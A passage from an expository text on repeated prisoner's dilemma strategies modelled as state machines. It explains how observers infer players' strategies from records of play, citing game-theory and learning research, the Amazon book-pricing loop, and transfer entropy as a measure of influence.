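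Their construction achieves this without a model of the opponent. The larger machine has a long list of random scripts, each slightly longer than *k* rounds, with a randomly chosen stretch marked in each. It plays a script and counts its wins in the marked stretch. If it won nearly every round there, it repeats that stretch, and otherwise it moves on to the next script. A *k*-state opponent must return to an earlier state during a script of more than *k* rounds. If the marked stretch begins and ends at the same opponent state, the moves that won once will win whenever the machine repeats them. With enough scripts, the machine almost certainly finds such a stretch. It then wins about as often as a perfect predictor would, without predicting anything, and the joint record settles into a cycle.

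### What slips do to a cycle

So far the players have followed their strategies exactly. Suppose instead that each player makes the opposite of its intended move with a small probability, which is the same whether it meant to cooperate or to defect.

Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally slip move between three patterns: steady cooperation, steady defection, and alternation between CD and DC. A slip during either steady pattern starts the alternation. Another slip ends it and leads to steady cooperation or steady defection with equal probability, depending on who slipped. Slips are equally likely in all three patterns, so each pattern lasts equally long on average. Over a long game, the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting. The alternation divides evenly between CD and DC, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time.

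This argument ignores rounds in which both players slip, but the result is exact. When both players use tit-for-tat, each of the four outcomes leads to a different next outcome. If all four are equally likely in one round, they stay equally likely in the next, because the strategies only reshuffle them and symmetric slips don't favour any of them. The same is true of win-stay-lose-shift against tit-for-tat, so that pair also spends a quarter of its time in each outcome, as do two players who flip fair coins. An observer who recorded only how often each outcome occurred, or the average payoff of 2.25 points, could not distinguish the three pairs or see that two of them have cycles.

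Some pairs can be recognised from their averages. If two win-stay-lose-shift players are cooperating and one slips, both defect in the next round and cooperate again the round after. With a slip rate of 1% per player, both cooperate in about 96% of rounds.

The order of outcomes still distinguishes pairs with the same averages. At the same slip rate, neither player slips in about 98% of rounds (0.99²). So about 98% of the time, DC leads to CD for two tit-for-tat players and to DD for win-stay-lose-shift against tit-for-tat. For coin flippers, each outcome follows a quarter of the time. Stretches without slips last about 50 rounds on average, long enough to show either cycle many times. But a repeated block no longer guarantees what happens next, because that proof assumed that the players never slip.

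### A loop without a cycle

Two players can also respond to each other by fixed rules without producing a cycle. In 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, from Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes tracking the two sellers' prices and working out how they set them. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

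The reported prices fit these rules closely. On the first day, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, bordeebook asked $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's price. Applying both rules twice raises that to $3,536,675.16, and by the end of the next day Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Applying them eight more times gives about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Adam Goucher recalculated the ratios in *Algorithmic traders gone wild* (2011), a mailing-list thread that reproduced Eisen's post, and found they varied by only about one part in a million.

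Each full round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled in just under three rounds. If the product had been exactly 1, the prices would have stayed constant, and if it had been less than 1, they would have fallen towards zero. Because it was greater than 1, neither seller ever returned to an earlier price under these rules. Each seller's price fed into the other's, which made a loop but not a cycle. No finite machine could follow the rules for ever, because it would need states to distinguish ever larger prices. But if the observer had recorded only profnath's price as a fraction of bordeebook's, the record would have alternated between 0.9983 and about 0.787, a cycle of period two.

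The growth ended on 19 April, when profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Eisen concluded that somebody had noticed. Bordeebook soon followed at $134.97, which is 1.270589 times profnath's price, so its rule still held at a price more than 100,000 times lower. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book at $237.19 on 23 April. Starting from $106.23, the two rules would have taken bordeebook's price from $134.97 to $171.20, $217.16 and then $275.45, with profnath's prices slightly below these, so they do not produce $237.19. At least one seller had probably changed its price or its rule by then.

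Eisen recovered the two multipliers and the order in which the sellers applied them, but he could only guess at their reasons. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Bordeebook's rule was stranger, because a seller who always charges more should get few sales. Some buyers might pay extra for a seller with more positive feedback, but Eisen preferred the explanation that bordeebook did not own the book and would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so its price had to cover that cost. Both explanations fit the same prices. The record also doesn't show whether profnath's program followed bordeebook in particular or whichever other new copy was cheapest, because there was only one other new copy.

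## Building a machine from a record of play

Eisen could recover the two sellers' rules because each was a single multiplication whose input and output were both visible in the prices. A state machine is harder to recover because its states never appear in the record. The observer has to work out at which moments of play the player was in the same state, using only what the player did next.

### Merging histories into states

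Suppose a tit-for-tat player plays three partners in turn, starting afresh with each. The observer does not know the player's strategy, but assumes it is deterministic and that the player carries it out without error. The table leaves out the partner's move in the last round of each match, because the record ends before the player can respond to it.

| Match | Partner's moves | Player's moves |
|---|---|---|
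| 1 | D, D, C | C D D C |
| 2 | D, C | C D C |
| 3 | C, D | C C D |

The observer first arranges the partner's moves as a tree. The tree starts from the empty history and branches wherever two partners moved differently, and each point is labeled with the player's next move. This tree has seven points. The player cooperated at the start and after the histories C, DC and DDC, and defected after D, CD and DD. The tree is already a machine that fits the record, with one state for each history, but it can't predict the player's move after a history that isn't in the record.

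To get a smaller machine, the observer tries to merge histories. If two histories lead to the same state, then adding the same partner moves to both must again lead to the same state, so one merge can force others. A merge fails if it puts a cooperation and a defection in the same state. Working from the shortest histories to the longest:

1. The player cooperated after C, as it did at the start. Merging these two forces CD to merge with D. The player defected after both, so the merge stands.
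2. The player defected after D, so D can't merge with the start and becomes a second state.
3. The player cooperated after DC, which merges with the start.
4. The player defected after DD. Merging DD with D forces DDC to merge with DC, and the player cooperated after both, so this merge stands too.

Every history now belongs to one of two states, which cannot merge because their actions differ. The result is the two-circle drawing of tit-for-tat, with all four arrows. If grim trigger had met the same three partners, it would have defected after DC and DDC. DC would then have merged with D instead of with the start, and the observer would have recovered grim trigger.

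Some conflicts appear only several moves later. Suppose Rubinstein's three-round punisher meets a partner who plays D, C, C, C, so that its own moves are C, D, D, D, C. The player defected after both D and DC, so these histories could be the same state. But then that state would lead back to itself whenever the partner cooperated, and the player would never have cooperated again. It did, so the two histories must be different states, and the same reasoning separates all four states. If the match had ended one round earlier, the observer would have found no conflict, merged the three punishing states into one, and concluded that the player never forgives.

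This procedure is fast because it never undoes a merge. The resulting machine always fits the record, but if the record happens to lack the evidence that would rule out a mistaken early merge, the machine can be wrong or larger than necessary.

### The size of the search

An observer could be sure of finding the smallest machine by trying them all. With two actions, each of *n* states can produce either C or D, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> possibilities. Each state also has two arrows, and each arrow can lead to any of the *n* states, which gives *n*<sup>2*n*</sup>. With the starting state fixed, there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> × *n*<sup>2*n*</sup> machines with labelled states.

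| States | Machines |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64 |
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | about 10²³ |

Many machines are equivalent, so the 64 two-state machines produce only 26 different strategies: always cooperate, always defect, and 24 that need both states. Even without duplicates, the number of machines grows quickly as states are added. A computer can check every four-state machine against a record in moments, but it can't check every ten-state machine.

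No one knows a way to shorten this search in general. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest machine consistent with a given set of observations is NP-hard. A fast algorithm for it would also give fast solutions to a large class of other problems that have no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that accepting a larger machine doesn't help if its size must stay within a fixed power of the smallest machine's size. If the smallest consistent machine has *n* states, no fast algorithm can guarantee one with at most *n*² states, or even *n*¹⁰⁰, unless all those other problems have fast solutions too.

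Both results concern the worst case, in which the observations may be any collection of histories. Boris Trakhtenbrot and Yan Barzdin had already shown that if the record contains the player's response to every history up to a sufficient length, merging finds the smallest machine in time polynomial in the size of the record. But there are 2<sup>*d*</sup> histories of length *d*, so a complete record is enormous unless *d* is small.

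Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, avoids the difficulty by letting the learner ask two kinds of question. The learner can ask what the player would do after a particular history, or propose a complete machine, which a teacher either confirms or rejects with a counterexample, a history on which the machine is wrong. With both kinds of question, the learner identifies the machine in time polynomial in its number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. A passive observer can't ask either kind. An active observer who can restart the player can answer the first kind by replaying the history to a fresh copy. Nobody in an ordinary experiment can answer the second, so the observer has to test the proposed machine on many histories and accept that a difference may remain.

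*Efficient Learning of Typical Finite Automata from Random Walks* (1993), by Yoav Freund and colleagues, gives conditions under which a passive observer can still succeed. An adversary may draw the machine's arrows in any way, but a coin toss decides each state's output, and the inputs are also random. For nearly all machines labelled this way, states that differ soon give different responses to random inputs. The observer can then use a short stretch of play to recognise a state when the machine returns to it, without any restarts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player's partner would have to cooperate and defect at random rather than respond to the player.

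### Learning an opponent while playing it

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch adapted Angluin's algorithm for a player that has no teacher and learns only from its own past games. In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), the player represents its opponent as a state machine, works out the best reply to that machine, plays it, and revises the machine when the opponent does something unexpected. The player is therefore a partner-modelling agent, although its opponent may be reflexive.

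Angluin's learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each test, which is a short sequence of further moves. Each cell contains the machine's response when the test follows the history, and histories with identical rows count as one state. Angluin's learner can fill an empty cell by querying the machine. Carmel and Markovitch's player uses the record of play if it contains that history followed by that test. Otherwise, it enters its current model's prediction and marks it as provisional. When a new move contradicts the model, the player first tries to resolve the conflict by changing provisional entries. It adds tests, which may add states, only if that fails. This is meant to keep the model small, though it cannot guarantee the smallest one.

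Suppose that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and both players have cooperated so far. The smallest model that fits this record has a single state and always cooperates. The best reply to that model is to defect, but the opponent then defects in the next round, which contradicts the model. So the player learns tit-for-tat by exploiting a partner it mistook for an unconditional cooperator, and it loses a round or two of cooperation. Against grim trigger, the same experiment would end cooperation for the rest of the game.

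### Players who slip

Merging histories works only if the player never makes a mistake. If the tit-for-tat player in the example above had mistakenly defected once, after DC, the observer would have merged DC with D. The observer could then not have merged DD with D, because the player cooperated after DDC, and would have ended up with a three-state machine that forgives a partner only after two defections. People make mistakes often enough that an observer needs a method that treats some moves as errors.

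Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, let each state choose its action at random, with its own probability of cooperating, while the arrows between states remain deterministic. An "85% tit-for-tat" player, for instance, makes tit-for-tat's move with probability 0.85 and the opposite move otherwise. They also suppose that a population contains several types of machine and that each person uses one type throughout. Write π<sub>*k*</sub> for the share of type *k* and *λ*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a* | *q*) for the probability that this type takes action *a* in state *q*. The likelihood of everybody's moves is then

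∏<sub>*i*</sub> ∑<sub>*k*</sub> π<sub>*k*</sub> ∏<sub>*t*</sub> *λ*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*<sub>*it*</sub> | *q*<sub>*it*</sub>)

where *a*<sub>*it*</sub> is person *i*'s move in round *t*, and *q*<sub>*it*</sub> is the state that a machine of type *k* would have reached by then. The innermost product covers all the rounds that the person played, the sum averages over the types that the person might be, and the outer product combines the people.

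Because the arrows between states are deterministic, the record determines which state any candidate machine is in each round. Only rounds in which two machines prescribe different moves provide evidence for one over the other. If a player copies its partner's previous move in three rounds where 85% grim trigger would most likely have done the opposite, each of those rounds favours 85% tit-for-tat by 0.85 to 0.15, and together they favour it by about 180 to 1.

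The observer doesn't know the action probabilities in advance, so the method averages over them. If a player cooperated *c* times and defected *d* times in some state, and all probabilities of cooperating were equally likely beforehand, then that state contributes *c*! *d*! / (*c* + *d* + 1)! to the likelihood. Averaging protects against unnecessary states. For a player with ten cooperations and ten defections, a machine that puts all the cooperations in one state and all the defections in another is about 32,000 times as likely as a one-state machine. But if the two states each contain five cooperations and five defections, the two-state machine is only half as likely. Engle-Warnick and colleagues used a slightly different starting assumption, which favoured probabilities near 0 and 1, and allowed at most three types with at most three states each.

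They could not check every combination of machines and assignments of people to types. The arrows in their machines depend on both players' moves, and their counting formula gives 243,000 ways to draw the arrows of a three-state machine, even after removing duplicates. They instead used a computer to move randomly through the combinations, visiting each in proportion to its probability.

A test of the method used eight simulated players, four of them 85% grim trigger and four 85% tit-for-tat, whose partners cooperated at random 40% or 60% of the time. The method assigned all eight to the right groups. Assuming two types, it gave a probability of 0.89 that the second group had exactly tit-for-tat's arrows. It did worse at counting the types, giving a probability of 0.77 that there were three.

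The human data came from students in Montreal, who played 20 games each against changing partners. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so games lasted five rounds on average. The analysis covers one session, with eight people. Assuming two types, it found these machines:

- Five people used a three-state machine that began cautiously, cooperating about 42% of the time. If the partner cooperated, it moved to a state in which it nearly always cooperated, and if the partner defected, to one in which it nearly always defected. In most of the likely versions, a single defection during mutual cooperation only sent it back to the cautious state.
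- Three people began by defecting and then mostly copied the partner, as tit-for-tat does.

Neither machine punishes harshly enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. This finding about people matters because standard theory attributes cooperation in such games to the threat of punishment.

According to the abstract, there are two types, but the method gave a probability of only 0.28 to two types and 0.72 to three. It gave almost the same probabilities for the simulated players, who really were of two types, so eight people are too few to determine the number of types. The second machine is also less certain than the description suggests. Sixteen ways of drawing its arrows fitted almost equally well, and only four of the eight arrows were the same in all sixteen.

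### Estimating how common each strategy is

Economists more often begin with a list of strategies and estimate what share of people use each. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced the standard method, strategy frequency estimation, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). It assumes that each person follows one strategy on the list in every game and makes the prescribed move with probability β in each round. If strategy *k* prescribes *m*<sub>*ik*</sub> of the *n*<sub>*i*</sub> moves that person *i* made, the log-likelihood is

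∑<sub>*i*</sub> ln ∑<sub>*k*</sub> φ<sub>*k*</sub> β<sup>*m*<sub>*ik*</sub></sup> (1 − β)<sup>*n*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*<sub>*ik*</sub></sup>

and the method chooses the shares φ<sub>*k*</sub> and the accuracy β that make it as large as possible. This is the same kind of formula as Engle-Warnick and colleagues', except that the researcher supplies the machines and every state has the same error rate. The published tables often report a parameter γ as well, where β = 1/(1 + e<sup>−1/γ</sup>), so a γ of 0.26 means that people make the prescribed move 98% of the time.

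The method estimates what share of a population uses each strategy on a list, which takes less data than identifying each person's strategy. It can't estimate shares for strategies that aren't on the list, or separate shares for two strategies that prescribe the same moves throughout the record.

### Asking people for their strategies

A natural way to check the estimates is to compare them with the strategies people have in mind. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *Strategy Choice in The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma*, did this in a three-phase experiment. For the first 20 minutes, subjects played ordinary repeated games against changing partners. In the second phase they also wrote down a plan by answering five questions about what to do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They still chose every move themselves, but after each game they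 saw which moves the plan would have produced and could revise it. In the third phase the plan, now fixed, determined their moves in 15 games played for money. Subjects knew that this phase would start exactly 20 minutes after the second began, even in the middle of a game, so they had a reason to settle on a plan they were willing to use by then.

The main sessions involved 246 people in five treatments. Defecting against a cooperator earned 50 points, cooperating against a defector earned 12, and mutual defection earned each player 25. Mutual cooperation earned each player either 32 or 48, and the chance of another round was 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10. The table compares the percentage of stated plans that matched each strategy with the percentage estimated from the moves, using the six strategies from the 2011 paper. Those six also included always cooperate, win-stay-lose-shift and a strategy that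 punishes for two rounds.

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual cooperation | Tit-for-tat: stated / estimated | Grim trigger: stated / estimated | Always defect: stated / estimated | Stated plans not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 5 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 53 / 96 | 36 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 19 / 6 | 35 / 55 | 25 / 31 | 15 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 10 / 12 | 10 / 10 | 47 / 74 | 30 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 30 / 11 | 35 / 57 | 12 / 14 | 14 |
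| 9/10 | 32 | 39 / 52 | 17 / 16 | 14 / 24 | 28 |

The estimates usually identify the most common strategy, but some of the percentages are far off. The largest error is in the first row, where the method attributed almost everyone's play to always defect, although barely half had stated that plan. Many of the others had chosen strategies that weren't on the list, most often suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner. It looks exactly like always defect until a partner cooperates and the game continues. That was rare in this treatment, where half the games ended after one round and people cooperated in only about 7% of rounds.

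When Dal Bó and Fréchette added suspicious tit-for-tat to the list and limited the sample to plans the list covered, most of that error disappeared. In the first treatment, the share of always defect was now 73% in the stated plans and 76% in the estimates. In the treatment with the longest games, the share of tit-for-tat was 50% in both.

The better list did not remove the confusion between tit-for-tat and grim trigger in the fourth row. Tit-for-tat made up 36% of the plans but only 13% of the estimates, while grim trigger made up 41% of the plans and 56% of the estimates. Telling the two apart requires a partner who defects and then cooperates, followed by at least one more round. With a 3/4 chance of continuing, only 56% of games reach a third round. People in this treatment also cooperated in 77% of rounds, so there was little defection to forgive. Together the two strategies made up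 77% of the plans and 69% of the estimates, so the method estimated fairly well how many people cooperated until provoked, but not what they did afterwards.

Simulations in the same work support this explanation. When the partner cooperates or defects at random, the method comes close to the correct shares of grim trigger and always defect even with a single player, if that player plays enough games. Simulated experiments of the same size as the real ones also gave accurate results. But in those simulations the list always contained the strategies the players were using, which an observer of real people can't guarantee.

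Asking people for a plan could change how they play, and five questions may not let them state the plan they really have. Overall cooperation differed by less than five percentage points from the 2011 experiments, in which nobody stated a plan, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In one treatment, though, cooperation was significantly higher, by about seven points, than in the same sessions before people had to state plans. To test whether the five questions were too restrictive, Dal Bó and Fréchette offered other subjects a menu with longer-memory strategies, such as forgiving a partner until it has defected several times in a row. With a 90% chance of another round, 85% of subjects still chose a plan that needed only the last round. With a 95% chance, 75% did, and 92% of plans used no more than the last two rounds.

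### People who choose at random

Those plans had to be deterministic, so any randomness in people's play counted as error. Some researchers think the randomness is part of the strategy. *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Romero and Rosokha, 2023) describes two analyses of data from one treatment of the 2011 experiments. One used a list of deterministic strategies and estimated that 55% of people played tit-for-tat. The other, by Yves Breitmoser, allowed random strategies and estimated that 90% played "semi-grim". A semi-grim player cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after mutual defection. If only one player defected, it cooperates with some intermediate probability, which, unlike in tit-for-tat, doesn't depend on which player defected.

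To find out which description was right, Romero and Rosokha let 124 people write plans that used probabilities, such as cooperating 70% of the time after a particular outcome. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. As in the earlier experiment, the plans eventually determined the participants' moves, with money at stake.

In the final stage, 83 of the 124 plans included some real randomness. None was semi-grim, and only ten people qualified even when the researchers allowed every probability to be off by up to 25 percentage points. Many of the random plans were noisy versions of familiar strategies. The most common kind resembled tit-for-tat, with more cooperation after exploiting a partner than after being exploited. Of the 39 fully deterministic plans, 37 were tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect.

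Romero and Rosokha then ran both kinds of analysis on the moves these plans produced. With a list of deterministic strategies, the method counted noisy tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat and noisy grim trigger as grim trigger, which is a fair summary. With Breitmoser's list, semi-grim came out as one of the most popular strategies, although nobody had written it. An estimated share may therefore mean only that the strategy was the closest one available.

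The experiment is weaker evidence about how people play when nobody asks them for a plan. In the opening games, where they chose each move directly, people cooperated 35% of the time after a round in which they had cooperated and their partner had defected. By the final stage, they did so only 12% of the time. Either writing a plan or gaining experience made them less forgiving and less random. So semi-grim might still describe some people's unplanned play, though not what they choose on reflection.

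Some of the randomness may also have had a purpose. Romero and Rosokha point out that an occasional random defection can help a player learn which strategy a cooperating partner is using. In a record of moves, such a test would look the same as a mistake.

### Doing without a list

*Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games* (Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou, 2018) gives some prior probability to machines of every size, so the observer doesn't have to choose a list of candidates. Both the actions and the arrows between states can be random, so the record no longer determines which state a candidate machine is in. The observer has to infer the sequence of states along with the machine.

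The preference for small machines comes from a rule that makes well-used arrows more likely. Suppose that a player has been in state *l* when its partner made a certain move *n*<sub>*l*</sub> times, and that it went to state *k* on *n*<sub>*lk*</sub> of those occasions. The probability that it goes to *k* next time is

(αβ<sub>*k*</sub> + *n*<sub>*lk*</sub>) / (α + *n*<sub>*l*</sub>)

Here β<sub>*k*</sub> is the overall popularity of state *k* (unrelated to the accuracy β above), and α sets how much weight that popularity gets relative to past moves. With α = 0.5, β<sub>*k*</sub> = 0.5 and nine of ten previous moves going to *k*, the probability is 9.25/10.5, or about 88%. States that the player has not yet used always hold a small part of the popularity, so the machine can add states if the record requires them.

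The computer first guesses the player's state in every round. It then revisits the rounds one at a time and redraws each state, favouring those that explain the player's move and fit the states before and after. After many passes, the machines it has produced most often are the most probable.

When simulated players faced random partners, the method needed less data to recover tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift than to recover tit-for-two-tats, which has more states. It often predicted the next move correctly before it had found the right machine, because several machines that fit a short record predict the same next move. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the observations, the method found the right machine less often and built machines with too many states, because it treated some of the errors as part of the strategy.

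The researchers then applied the method to 41 pairs from the 2011 experiments whose games had lasted at least ten rounds. It rarely found tit-for-tat. Always defect was the most common result when the payoff for mutual cooperation was low, and always cooperate became more common as that payoff rose. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report that the original analysis of those experiments had attributed more than 80% of play to tit-for-tat and always defect. The choice of games may account for part of the difference, but they also give a simpler reason. Many pairs cooperated in every round or defected in every round, and a one-state machine fits such play as well as a two-state machine does. Because the prior gives more weight to machines with fewer states, the method classifies steady cooperators as unconditional even if they would have punished a defection.

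Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recognise that a prior that ignores payoffs is often implausible. If one player suddenly defects after three rounds of mutual cooperation, the record up to that point fits a partner who always cooperates and a partner who plays tit-for-two-tats equally well. Most people would guess the second, because unconditional cooperation invites exploitation. The researchers suggest that a future prior could give less weight to strategies that earn low payoffs. That would bring the observer's conclusions closer to those of a person who expects players to be sensible, but it would also assume part of what the observer is meant to learn.

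In one longer game of 23 rounds, the method found that both players were probably using three or more states. The researchers take this as a sign that people's strategies are more complex than tit-for-tat. But errors alone could just as well have inflated the number of states, as they did in the simulations. The players may also have been predicting each other and changing their predictions as they went. None of these methods would show this, because they represent every player as a machine. Other researchers instead fit programs that may contain a model of the opponent.

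## Whether the record shows agents reacting to each other

An agent that uses predictions of its partner to choose its moves will usually respond in some way to what the partner does. The observer can therefore check the record for any response before asking whether the agents model each other. This check can miss agents that would respond but never had a reason to, and it can also pick up apparent responses between agents that have no contact with each other.

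### Responses that play never called for

Suppose that two players cooperate for ten rounds, and that each makes its strategy's move with probability β, as in Dal Bó and Fréchette's method. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all prescribe cooperation in every one of these rounds, so one player's moves have the same likelihood under each:

P(ten Cs | always cooperate) = P(ten Cs | tit-for-tat) = P(ten Cs | grim trigger) = β¹⁰

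If β is 0.95, this is about 0.6. An observer who thought tit-for-tat twice as likely as grim trigger before the game should still think so after ten rounds or ten thousand. The record counts against always defect, whose likelihood is (1 − β)¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose the partner defects in round 11 and cooperates in round 12, the two moves that distinguish these strategies. Suppose also that the player defects in round 12 and cooperates in round 13.

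| Strategy | Prescribed moves in rounds 12 and 13 | Likelihood of D, C |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C | (1 − β)β |
| Tit-for-tat | D, C | β² |
| Grim trigger | D, D | β(1 − β) |

With β at 0.95, the player's two responses favour tit-for-tat over either rival by 19 to 1, after ten rounds that favoured nothing.

An experimenter playing as the partner could defect on purpose, but the defection can also happen by accident. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. In most sessions it reversed each move with probability 1/8, and in the others with probability 1/16 or not at all. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not whether their partner had meant to make the move they saw. If a partner means to cooperate for ten rounds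 and the reversal rate is 1/8, there is a 70% chance that it will defect by accident in the first nine, leaving at least one round in which the record can show a response. At a rate of 1/16, the chance is 44%.

Slips also make the responses they reveal weaker evidence of a player's strategy. With an error rate of 1/8, a player makes the move its strategy prescribes only seven times in eight, so a single response can favour one strategy over another by at most 7 to 1. When the partner means to cooperate throughout, slips on about one move in seven give the most evidence per round for distinguishing always-cooperate from tit-for-tat, because beyond that rate the added noise outweighs the evidence from extra slips.

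People are also more lenient when they know that slips happen, which makes sense because a defection may have been an accident. In the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, Fudenberg and colleagues found that people cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds just after their partner's first defection. In comparable games without errors, the figure was 13–42%. An observer who relied on slips to learn how people respond to defection would therefore overestimate how lenient they are when every move is deliberate.

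A change of partner supplies new moves too, since some partners open with a defection. It can also reset a player's behavior. A grim trigger player that would punish one partner forever starts cooperating again with the next, so the observer sees its first response to a defection more than once. Each person in the experiment met about eight to twelve partners and never met the same one twice. The reset is incomplete if people carry suspicion from one match into the next.

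Random endings help the observer see what follows a defection, though they don't produce defections. If everyone knew which round was the last, many players would defect in it, and the record would end before anyone could respond. The chance of another round also has to be high enough, because when it is 1/2, seven matches in eight last three rounds or fewer. Fudenberg and colleagues wanted to see how far back players look, so they chose 7/8, which reduces that share to one in three.

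### What people infer when several strategies fit

If play doesn't include the necessary moves, the observer's conclusion depends on what seemed likely beforehand. Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, tested what people conclude in this situation. They showed 46 people nine records of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and asked them to draw, for each record, the state machine most likely to have produced one player's moves. The software allowed at most five states, so nobody could simply copy out all ten moves. For one record chosen at random, participants earned $2 for each round in which their machine matched the player's move, and another $5 if someone else in the room had drawn the same machine.

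Five of the records each fitted only one of the study's seven standard strategies. Most people recognised always cooperate (40 of the 46) and always defect (39). About half recognised tit-for-tat (23) and the version that opens with a defection (24). Only 17 recognised a player that cooperates three times and then always defects, whatever its partner does.

The next table shows how many people drew each strategy for three records that each fitted more than one. The counting player here cooperates four times, then defects forever.

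| Partner's moves | Player's moves | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCCDCDDCCD | CCCCDDDDDD | 23 | does not fit | 4 |
| CCCDDDDDDD | CCCCDDDDDD | 21 | 11 | 1 |
| CCCCDDDDDD | CCCCCDDDDD | 18 | 12 | does not fit |

In the first row, 23 people saw a player punishing its partner and only four saw a player ignoring its partner, although both machines reproduce all ten moves. Some people saw punishment even where the record ruled it out. The player that cooperates three times first defected in the same round as its partner, so its defection could not have been a response. Twelve people still drew grim trigger, which would have cooperated in that round.

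Cusson and Engle-Warnick conclude that people tend to infer punishment when the data fit several strategies. But grim trigger has two states, while counting to four takes five, the most that the software allowed. The $5 bonus also gave people a reason to draw whatever they expected others to draw. Tit-for-tat has two states, like grim trigger, and between those two the preference for the harsher punishment was weaker. The split of 18 to 12 could easily be chance, and a direct test of 21 against 11 gives a p-value of about 0.08. The experiment shows that people prefer a reacting player to a counting one, but it can't establish whether that is because they readily see punishment or because they prefer machines with fewer states.

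### Two clocks

The counting player is like a clock because it moves from state to state regardless of what its partner does. Two clocks can produce any repeating joint record by playing their moves from fixed lists. If the record repeats every *p* rounds, each clock needs *p* states, plus one for each round before the repetition starts.

Win-stay-lose-shift and tit-for-tat produce the three-round cycle CD, DC, DD if tit-for-tat opens with D. The first player repeats C, D, D and the second repeats D, C, D. Two three-state clocks make the same moves as these two-state machines, which react to each other. If every player follows its machine with accuracy β, a record of *T* rounds has likelihood β<sup>2*T*</sup> under both explanations, so more rounds of the cycle would not favour either explanation. The record also fits a mixed pair, in which one player reacts and the other is a clock.

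An observer who prefers fewer states will choose the reacting pair, which has four states in total, while the two clocks have six. If the observer knows that neither player has more than two states, the cycle proves that both react, because a two-state machine that doesn't react to its partner can't repeat a pattern with a period of three.

Without that knowledge, the answer depends on how the observer measures simplicity. A three-state clock is a list of three moves, so there are eight possible clocks. There are 64 two-state machines. The record never shows how either player responds to mutual cooperation, so two of these machines fit each player's moves. If we drew machines at random, a pair of two-state machines would match the record with probability (2/64)², or 1 in 1,024, and a pair of clocks with probability (1/8)², or 1 in 64. By this count, the clocks are 16 times as likely as the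 two-state machines.

A disturbance provides better evidence. Suppose that in round 4 the second player cooperates by mistake.

| Round | Reacting pair | Two clocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CD | CD |
| 2 | DC | DC |
| 3 | DD | DD |
| 4 (slip) | CC | CC |
| 5 | CC | DC |
| 6 | CC | DD |
| 7 | CC | CD |

The slip moves the reacting pair into steady cooperation but does not change what the clocks do afterward. To explain the reacting pair's record as the work of clocks, someone would have to assume four more slips in the next three rounds. The sudden fall in profnath's price on Amazon was a similar disturbance. Bordeebook's price then fell too, which would not have happened if its program had been raising the price on a fixed schedule.

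### A shared signal

Agents can stay in step without reacting to each other, either because they started together, as clocks do, or because they follow the same outside signal. For example, if two players see the same coin flip before each round, and both cooperate on heads and defect on tails, their moves will always match. Their record will contain only CC and DD, in random order with no cycle.

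Shared coin flips are more misleading when one player follows them with a delay. Suppose the first player follows the current flip and the second follows the previous one. The second player then always repeats the first player's last move, as tit-for-tat would against a partner who chose at random. A mistake can again separate the two explanations. If the first player defects by mistake when the flip means cooperate, tit-for-tat will copy the defection on the next move, while a second player following the coin will cooperate.

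A shared language model may also be a common cause of agents' behavior. If agents built from the same model receive the same instructions and news, they may act alike without any contact.

### Measuring influence with transfer entropy

Researchers often look for influence in records like these with a quantity called transfer entropy, which Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced. It measures how much the partner's past improves a prediction of the player's next move, once the prediction already uses the player's own past. For a partner *Y* and a player *X*, it is

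*T*<sub>*Y*→*X*</sub> = ∑ *p*(*x*′, *x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*′ | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*x*′ | *x*) ]

where *x*′ is the player's next move, *x* its last *k* moves and *y* the partner's last *l* moves. The sum covers every combination of the three. If the partner's moves add nothing, the two probabilities inside the brackets are equal, the logarithm is zero and so is the transfer entropy.

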